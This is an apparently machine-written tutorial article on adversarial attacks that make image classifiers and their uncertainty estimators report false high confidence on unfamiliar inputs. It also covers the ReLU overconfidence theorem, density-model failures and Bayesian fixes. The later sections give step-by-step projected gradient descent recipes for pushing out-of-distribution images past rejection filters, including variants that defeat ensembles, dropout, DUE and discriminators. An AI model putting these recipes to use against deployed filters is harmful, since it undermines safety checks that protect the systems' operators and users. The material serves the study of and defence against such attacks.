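# Adversarial inputs that cause false confidence, and adversarial training of confidence estimators

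## What does it mean for a model to report uncertainty, and when is its confidence false?

Many machine-learning models give each answer a score for how far it should be trusted. Systems that use these models act on the answer when the score is high, and reject the case or pass it to a person when the score is low. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office that sorts letters by postal code and hands the doubtful ones to a human. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the goal as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use cannot.

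The filter works only if the confidence score drops on inputs that the model has no basis for judging. Often the score stays high, and an attacker can keep it high by making small changes to the input. Developers try to prevent this with adversarial training of confidence estimators, in which they produce such altered inputs during training and penalise the model for high confidence on them.

### From logits to a decision

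A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Take an image classifier with three classes: cat, dog and ship. For each image it computes three numbers, called logits, and a larger logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the largest of the three probabilities, is 0.67. If the operator has set a rejection threshold of 0.9, the system rejects this image. If the logits were (6, 3, 0), the confidence would be about 0.95 and the system would accept the image.

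The second set of logits is the first multiplied by three. This leaves the ranking of the classes and the answer unchanged, but the scale determined whether the answer passed the filter. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially because the exponential function grows so fast. An attacker can therefore get an image past the filter by scaling up the logits without changing the answer.

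Entropy is a common alternative to the top probability, and it takes the whole list into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. For three classes, the maximum is 1.10 (with natural logarithms). The rejected image above has an entropy of 0.83, and the accepted one has 0.21. Unlike confidence, entropy rises with uncertainty.

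### Noise, ignorance and calibration

A model can be uncertain because of noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, or because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, explains the difference with roulette. Nobody can predict a single spin of a fair wheel, however well they understand the wheel, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. A player who must choose among several wheels without knowing how each one works has epistemic uncertainty, which more observation would reduce. Similarly, a digit classifier faces aleatoric uncertainty when a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, and epistemic uncertainty when it is given a photograph of a house.

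A single network's probabilities do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but those of several networks can, at least in part. Suppose two networks both assign 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog". Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. If instead one network assigns all its probability to "cat" and the other all of it to "dog", the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement. Researchers measure the part that comes from disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the averaged prediction. This difference, called mutual information, is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers of everyday objects and finds that mutual information separates familiar from unfamiliar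 images most reliably, though the ranking can depend on the kind of unfamiliar data.

The distinction between noise and ignorance is less firm than in the roulette example. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another.

Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that a small, older network was nearly calibrated on a standard set of photographs, while a much deeper modern one was more accurate but considerably overconfident. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training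 images correctly, raising its confidence can still lower its training loss. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. For example, dividing (6, 3, 0) by 3 gives (2, 1, 0), which lowers the confidence without changing the answer.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the test data come from the same source as the training data, and calibration can fail when they don't. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, calibrated classifiers on familiar images and then tested them on increasingly distorted ones. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error at first, but the error rose sharply as the distortion grew. They also gave a classifier of handwritten digits a set of printed letters, and most of the methods they compared produced high confidence. Guo and colleagues' sense of calibration doesn't apply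 to letters, because no answer from 0 to 9 is correct. The only sensible confidence is a low one, ideally 0.1 for each of the ten digits.

The letters are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the model was not trained on and to which none of its answers applies. Digits from the same source as the training set are in-distribution. Some papers also count a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, such as a drawing of a dog, as OOD. Because a drawn dog still has a correct label, only the narrower meaning matters for false confidence, which is high reported confidence when the model has no good basis for any answer.

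### How models produce an uncertainty score

The simplest uncertainty estimator is softmax confidence, the highest probability in the model's softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for more elaborate detectors.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the deep ensemble, a set of networks, typically five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities, so its top probability is lower when they predict different classes.

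Bayesian neural networks replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions over it. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with relatively little computation by running the same input through one network many times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and averaging the results.

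Other methods estimate uncertainty from distance and need only one network and one pass. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class in the network's features, the internal numbers from which the network computes its answer. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) pass the features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. All three methods constrain the network during training so that its features preserve distances between inputs. Without the constraint, an image unlike the training data could have features close to those of a familiar class.

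Dirichlet models, also called evidential models, output a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities instead of a single list. Their outputs represent the amount of evidence for each class, and a small total indicates that the prediction is uncertain because there is little evidence for any class.

Developers can add a feature-distance score to a classifier after training. They fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class, then score a new input by the distance from its features to the nearest distribution. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class varies little.

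Finally, a developer can train a separate discriminator that only outputs whether an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, OpenGAN, which trains its discriminator partly on artificially generated unfamiliar images.

### Measuring whether the score works

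The usual test mixes in-distribution and OOD inputs and checks whether the in-distribution ones get higher confidence scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three in-distribution images receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD images receive 0.80 and 0.60. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.70 against 0.80 is wrong), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

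AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so it can be high even when the confidences themselves are useless. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 0.91, above the 0.9 threshold in the earlier example. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

A second measure, the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positives (FPR95), uses a single threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs (the true positives), then measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports FPR95 alongside AUROC. FPR95 is closer than AUROC to what an operator experiences, because a deployed filter has one threshold and must accept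 most of its ordinary traffic.

On unaltered data, the estimators do fairly well, and the elaborate ones often have only a modest lead. In a common benchmark, models are trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object such as airplanes and dogs, and the OOD inputs are SVHN images, which show house numbers photographed from the street. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists published AUROCs for this pair from a single study: 0.906 for softmax confidence, 0.927 for DUQ and 0.933 for an ensemble. With clothing as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar, DUQ led by far more, with 0.955 against 0.843 for softmax confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the gold standard and consider DUQ and DUE comparable to them for OOD detection.

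### Three ways to fail

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to alter the model's output. In an image, it may change every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker gets a large effect by calculating which direction of change the model is most sensitive to, whereas random noise of the same size usually has little effect. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually given as the maximum change to any one pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

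In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training images at each step to fool the current model, then trains it on the perturbed images with their original labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included a light version, with changes of 1 per cent of the input range, as an optional part of their method for training ensembles, to smooth the predictions around the training images. Adversarial training can keep the original labels because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat. A house number has no correct label in a classifier of animals and vehicles, so training against perturbed out-of-distribution inputs needs another target, such as equal probability for every class.

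Three failures are easy to confuse. The first is an ordinary adversarial example, in which an attacker perturbs a familiar input, such as a photograph of a cat, until the classifier labels it "dog". The correct label was one of the classifier's options, and the attack reduces accuracy.

Natural overconfidence occurs without an attacker. The random noise that scored 0.91 as a handwritten digit is one example. Valdenegro-Toro describes another, in which a digit classifier with Monte Carlo dropout reports very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing. Ordinary testing can measure how often these accidents happen on a given kind of data.

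The main subject here is an unfamiliar input that an attacker has crafted to look familiar to the model. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) give an image of a house number, the digit 4, to a DUE model trained on CIFAR-10. The model predicts "airplane" with a confidence of about 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would correctly reject the image. After a perturbation with a budget of 0.031, the prediction is still "airplane", but the confidence is above 0.9 and the image passes. No measure of accuracy would detect this change, because the label is meaningless both before and after the attack. The example is one form of overconfidence attack, the general name for crafting an input to lower the reported uncertainty, whether or not the label changes.

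An AUROC measured on unaltered images of house numbers is weak evidence about altered ones, because an attacker does not choose images at random. Researchers therefore also compute an adversarial AUROC, which they measure after attacking the OOD inputs. In the example with five images, suppose an attacker raises the confidence of both unfamiliar images to 0.97. Only the familiar image at 0.99 now scores higher, so two of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter accepts both of the attacker's images and still rejects the familiar one at 0.70.

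## Why are neural networks confident far from their training data?

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents some of the best-known cases of false confidence. Its images look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but image classifiers labelled them as familiar objects with near certainty. The researchers mainly used an evolutionary algorithm to produce them, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has received the highest probability so far. At each step, it randomly alters one of the kept images, runs the result through the classifier, and replaces the kept image for any class where the new one gets a higher probability.

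Nguyen and colleagues ran this search in two ways. In one, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently, so the images still look like static. In the other, a small pattern-generating network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which gives images with symmetry and repetition. By generation 200, a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST gave both kinds of image a median confidence of 0.9999. A classifier for ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 0.22 after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 0.99 or above. For patterned images, its median confidence reached 0.88 after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

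The patterned images often contain a fragment of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the experimenters erased some copies of a repeated element, confidence often dropped a little, which suggests that the network added up local features and made little use of how they fit together. A classifier learns to tell its classes apart, and red stitching is enough for that as long as every image shows one of the thousand objects. Some of the images also fooled a second network with a different architecture. Retraining the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra class did not prevent new runs of evolution from fooling it.

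### The ReLU theorem

Inputs like these can also be found without an evolutionary search. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For almost every input x and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class k for which the softmax confidence at $\alpha x$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows, this confidence tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the same region of input space, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

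The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either copies its input (on) or outputs zero (off). For a fixed on/off pattern across all units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with one affine function each. Linear inequalities define each region, so it is a convex polytope, which means the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

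The ray that starts at the origin and passes through x cannot leave a region and come back, because each region is convex. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row k of V. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. (Two classes tie only for exceptional inputs, hence "almost every" in the theorem.) Its lead over another class l is

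$$g_l(\alpha) = \alpha\,\langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + (a_{k^*} - a_l)$$

The first term has a positive slope, so the lead grows linearly and without limit. Written in terms of these leads, the confidence is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-g_l(\alpha)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance from the decision boundary. Its confidence is 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20, even though the input has not become any more like a cat or a dog.

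Temperature scaling only delays this. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the growth of the gap to 0.1 per unit, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 50 instead of 10. No fixed temperature stops the gap from growing. A rejection threshold does not help either, since the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, the usual forms of pooling, and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The result is about ReLU networks, not all neural networks, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate it.

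### A classifier that does become unsure

Hein and colleagues set against this an older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the N training points:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Here $\alpha_{kl}$ is the weight of training point l for class k, and $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all training points every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. The theorem says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed differences between their weights. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of 1/K as soon as

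$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, A = 100 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

The ReLU network's logits continue in straight lines where there are no data, which forces the network to be confident there. The softmax and training loss can't be the cause, because both networks use the same ones. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem, and later researchers built architectures with such a guarantee.

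### What the theorem leaves out

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images by the smallest factor that raised a normally trained classifier's confidence to 0.999. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN.

Most of these scaled inputs are no longer images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images. When they clipped the scaled noise to the valid pixel range, the networks still had confidence above 0.95 on between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of it. This is an experimental finding about these particular networks, and the proof does not imply it. Clipping also changes the noise substantially, setting about 88 per cent of pixel values to the maximum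 at the CIFAR-10 scaling factor of 8.1.

The theorem explains even less about the attack on the house number, which changed no pixel by more than 0.031. The altered image stays inside the box and close to the original. Whether a small change can raise the confidence depends on how quickly the logits change near that image, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Outside images, some inputs are unbounded. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to classifiers that predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a future time, which can grow without limit. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years past the observed time points, within the range a doctor might ask about.

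### A Bayesian last layer

One proposed way out is a cheap kind of Bayesian neural network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, take a trained network and replace the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. They set its width from the curvature of the training loss, a method called the Laplace approximation. For two classes, the logit gap then has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the confidence is approximately

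$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}s^2}}$$

Far from the data, the mean gap m and the standard deviation s both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off. If the mean gap grows by 0.5 per unit, as before, and the standard deviation does too, the confidence is 0.82 at distance 10 (instead of 0.993) and stays below about 0.83 at any distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in the two-class case the limit is always below 1, but it can be far from 0.5, which would mean complete uncertainty between the two classes.

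Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on noise images multiplied by 100. In four two-class tasks, ordinary networks had average confidences between 0.99 and 1.00, and temperature scaling lowered them to 0.96 at best. The Bayesian last layer lowered them to between 0.51 and 0.68. The test favored this method, because they had tuned it to give low confidence on uniform noise. The method also lowered confidence on familiar data. The average for digits fell from 0.999 to 0.79, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would reject many good inputs.

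With more than two classes there is no proof, and the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.17. The MNIST classifier's confidence stayed at 0.999, with an AUROC of 0.10, so the noise usually scored higher than real digits. The MNIST result contradicts the paper's statement that all the Bayesian methods perform well on far-away inputs. A version that covered all the layers, which needs more computation, did better on MNIST, with a confidence of 0.56 and an AUROC of 0.97.

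A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), traces the remaining overconfidence to the standard deviation, which grows only as fast as the mean. It adds a term that makes the standard deviation grow faster, so the confidence tends to 1/K. Like the original theorem, these limits concern distant inputs and do not protect against small changes to an image.

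### Density models

Developers can instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to estimate the probability density of the training inputs, also called their likelihood. They then reject any input to which the second model assigns a low density. This seems safe because a density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so a model that raises it on the training data has to lower it elsewhere.

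In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image reversibly into a list of numbers that should follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. It computes the image's exact density from those numbers and how much the conversion stretches the space around the image. They report densities in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on the house numbers of SVHN. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that difference makes the density assigned to a typical house number higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) report an AUROC below 0.10 for this pair, far worse than guessing.

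Two other families of density model showed the same reversal, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour received even higher likelihoods, at 0.59 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to variance. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs, near the centre, where the density is high. If they are right, greying an image should raise its likelihood, and it did. An attacker could presumably use ordinary photo-editing software to do the same.

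Variance cannot be the full explanation, though. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) completely reversed the order of the likelihoods by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes a mechanism that fits this result. Each layer of a flow predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any structured image, so a flow trained on clothing also predicts handwritten digits well, particularly their black backgrounds. Faint noise makes these predictions less accurate. The same flows could separate two datasets when the researchers trained them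 explicitly to do so, which means they did not lack the capacity. The researchers attribute the failure to the flows' inductive biases, the assumptions built into their design, which favour solutions that give most structured images a high likelihood. Changing the design of the layers improved detection.

A better fit to the training data would not necessarily help. Kim and Yoon use a decomposition from *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). For familiar data P, foreign data Q and a model $p_\theta$, the difference in average log-likelihood is

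$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\Vert p_\theta) - D(P\Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

D measures how badly the model fits each dataset, and H is entropy, roughly how varied the data are. For a perfect model, $D(P\Vert p_\theta)$ is zero, but the difference is still negative if the foreign data are sufficiently less varied than the familiar data. Suppose both datasets follow one-dimensional bell curves with the same centre, with standard deviation 1 for the familiar data and 0.1 for the foreign data. Under the exact density of the familiar data, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the familiar points and −0.92 for the foreign ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, detection improved steadily as the researchers made a density model worse.

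A flow can assign high density to images of house numbers yet never generate one, because probability is density multiplied by volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that familiar inputs need not lie where the density is highest. A standard bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples fall about 55 units away because there is far more volume there. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, neither too low nor too high. This test caught several of the problem datasets, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it cannot work when unfamiliar inputs have likelihoods similar to those of familiar ones.

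*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to simple images, which vary in fewer independent ways and so occupy a thinner slice of the space. Suppose a model assigns only 0.1 per cent of its probability to such a slice. If the slice is 10,000 times thinner in one direction than the region of familiar images, and otherwise the same size, its density is still ten times higher. The paper's detector accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in enough directions. It matched or beat the best results of other detectors built on the same models.

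The tendency to assign higher density to simple images seems to depend surprisingly little on the training data. Lu and colleagues trained a Glow model on a single, very complex photograph and used it to rank the CIFAR-10 test images by density. The ranking still ran from simple to complex, and its correlation with the ranking from a model trained on the full dataset was 0.84 to 0.89. For iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel, the correlation was at least 0.94. A third model, PixelCNN++, did not produce this ranking when trained on only one image, but did when trained on the most complex tenth of the dataset. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why so many kinds of network share this tendency.

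## How is an input crafted to raise a model's confidence?

An attacker who wants an image of a house number to pass as an airplane can change each pixel only slightly. The attacker adjusts the pixels in small steps to maximise the model's confidence, and ten steps can be enough.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Zeng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and weights and can compute how each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may include probabilities or just a label. Researchers often test against white-box attackers because a defence that works against someone with full knowledge of the model should also work against someone who knows less.

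Partial knowledge of a model can be nearly as useful to an attacker as full knowledge. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small Bayesian network that predicts a wine's quality from eleven chemical measurements. They altered the measurements to raise the predicted quality to a target of 3. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's architecture. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73 on average.

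In all these attacks the model is already trained, and the attacker changes only the input. A limit of 0.016 on the change to each pixel value is about 4 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some papers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the two kinds of limit are not comparable. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.016 gives a Euclidean length of 0.89.

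Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the confidence on an OOD image reaches the rejection threshold, which they set at 0.9, whichever class the model predicts. For an OOD image x, the attacker therefore looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_k\ p_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

### Projected gradient descent on confidence

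Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so attackers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). An ordinary attack on accuracy uses PGD to lower the probability of the correct class. An OOD image has no correct class, so Zeng and colleagues take the class that the model already ranks first, $\hat{y}$, and raise its probability. They do this by lowering the loss $\ell = -\log p_{\hat{y}}$:

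1. Run the current image through the model and note the top class.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step η in whichever direction lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip any value that is now more than epsilon from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 1, ten times in their main experiments.

As a formula, each round is

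$$x' \leftarrow \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x' - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.400, the budget is 0.016 and the step is 0.004. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 0.416 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.420, but clipping returns it to 0.416. If the sign later changes, the value moves back down.

In the paper's text, the target class is fixed from the original image, while its algorithm chooses the top class again in every round. The target is usually the same either way, because each step strengthens the class that already ranks highest.

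Raising confidence in the model's top class is easier than raising it in another chosen class, because the top class already has the highest logit. In the earlier example, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. An attacker might have the budget to raise the target's logit by 4 relative to each of the others. If the target is cat, its leads grow from 1 and 2 to 5 and 6, and its confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.99. If the target is ship, it starts 2 behind cat and 1 behind dog, so it ends only 2 and 3 ahead. Its confidence is then 0.84, and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 still rejects the image.

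Targeting the top class is only a heuristic, because a class with a lower initial score may respond more strongly to changes in the pixels. An attacker with enough time can try every class and keep the best result.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) compares an attack that targets the model's top class with one that targets the most likely wrong class. When the wrong class was the target, uncertainty first rose as the image approached the boundary between the two classes, and fell only after the image had crossed it. Targeting the top class avoids this initial rise.

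### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. A linear classifier with two classes, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is $s$, its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Let every weight be 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative, and let the image start with a score of 0, which means a confidence of 0.50. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 0.016 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0016 to the score, but they all push in the same direction:

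$$3{,}072 \times 0.1 \times 0.016 \approx 4.9$$

The confidence rises to $1/(1+e^{-4.9})$, or 0.993.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 0.016 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.09, which takes the confidence to 0.52. The effect of a crafted change also depends on the number of pixels. With the 784 values of an MNIST digit, the same weights and budget would move the score by 1.25 and the confidence to 0.78.

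For a linear model, one step of size epsilon using the sign of the gradient is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this step, called the fast gradient sign method, also works on neural networks because they are close enough to linear. It often does work, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original and altered images lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image can therefore be inaccurate a short distance away, so PGD takes small steps and computes a new gradient at each one.

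### Adapting the attack to the estimator

The same loop works on other uncertainty estimators once the attacker replaces the softmax probability with the score that the estimator reports.

For a deep ensemble, the attacker averages the networks' probabilities for the top class and follows the gradient of the average. If a pixel change raises the probability in one network and lowers it in another, the effects partly cancel, so the attack favours changes that raise it in most of the networks. Zeng and colleagues used one attack step on their ensembles and ten on the other estimators, so their ensemble results come from a weaker test.

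Monte Carlo dropout switches off different units on every pass, and a gradient from one pass may be wrong for the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the standard remedy for randomised classifiers, which relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x f(x)]$$

The attacker runs the model several times at each step and averages the gradients. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the same procedure for networks with random weights or activations. Ledda and colleagues used 30 passes at each of 150 steps, or 4,500 passes per image.

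DUE draws random samples from a Gaussian distribution before it computes its probabilities. The attacker differentiates through this step by writing each sample as $\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u$, where the noise $u$ does not depend on the image. With $u$ held fixed, the sample changes smoothly with the pixels. DUE already uses this method, called the reparametrisation trick, in training.

Averaging needs more care when the objective is not a simple average. Arce and colleagues push an averaged prediction μ towards a target G by minimising $(\mu - G)^2$. The gradient is $2(\mu - G)\nabla\mu$, a product of two averages. If the attacker estimates both from the same random samples, their errors are correlated and the product is biased, so Arce and colleagues draw separate samples for each. Their attacks only require sampling from the model's predictions and taking gradients, so they work on many kinds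 of Bayesian model.

DUQ is easier to attack because it involves no sampling. The attacker changes the image so that its features move towards the nearest class centre. DUQ computes both the label and the uncertainty from the distances to these centres, so one objective controls both. The same approach applies to a Mahalanobis score.

With a Dirichlet model, the attacker can target the predicted distribution's differential entropy, which is low when the distribution is concentrated on similar lists of class probabilities. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) lowered this entropy on OOD inputs and raised it on familiar ones. With a separate discriminator, the attacker raises its "in-distribution" output. If a system requires the classifier to be confident and the discriminator to classify the input as in-distribution,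 the attacker has to raise both scores with the same change.

An indirect attack can lower a model's reported uncertainty more than an attack on the score itself. Ledda and colleagues compared two attacks on dropout models and ensembles. One minimised the variance between the predictions, and the other, their stabilising attack, pushed the average prediction towards its top class. The stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more effectively. Low variance alone does not guarantee high confidence, because the predictions can be similar while each spreads its probability across several classes.

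A similar problem occurred in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Minimising the variance left high uncertainty along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background", removed this uncertainty.

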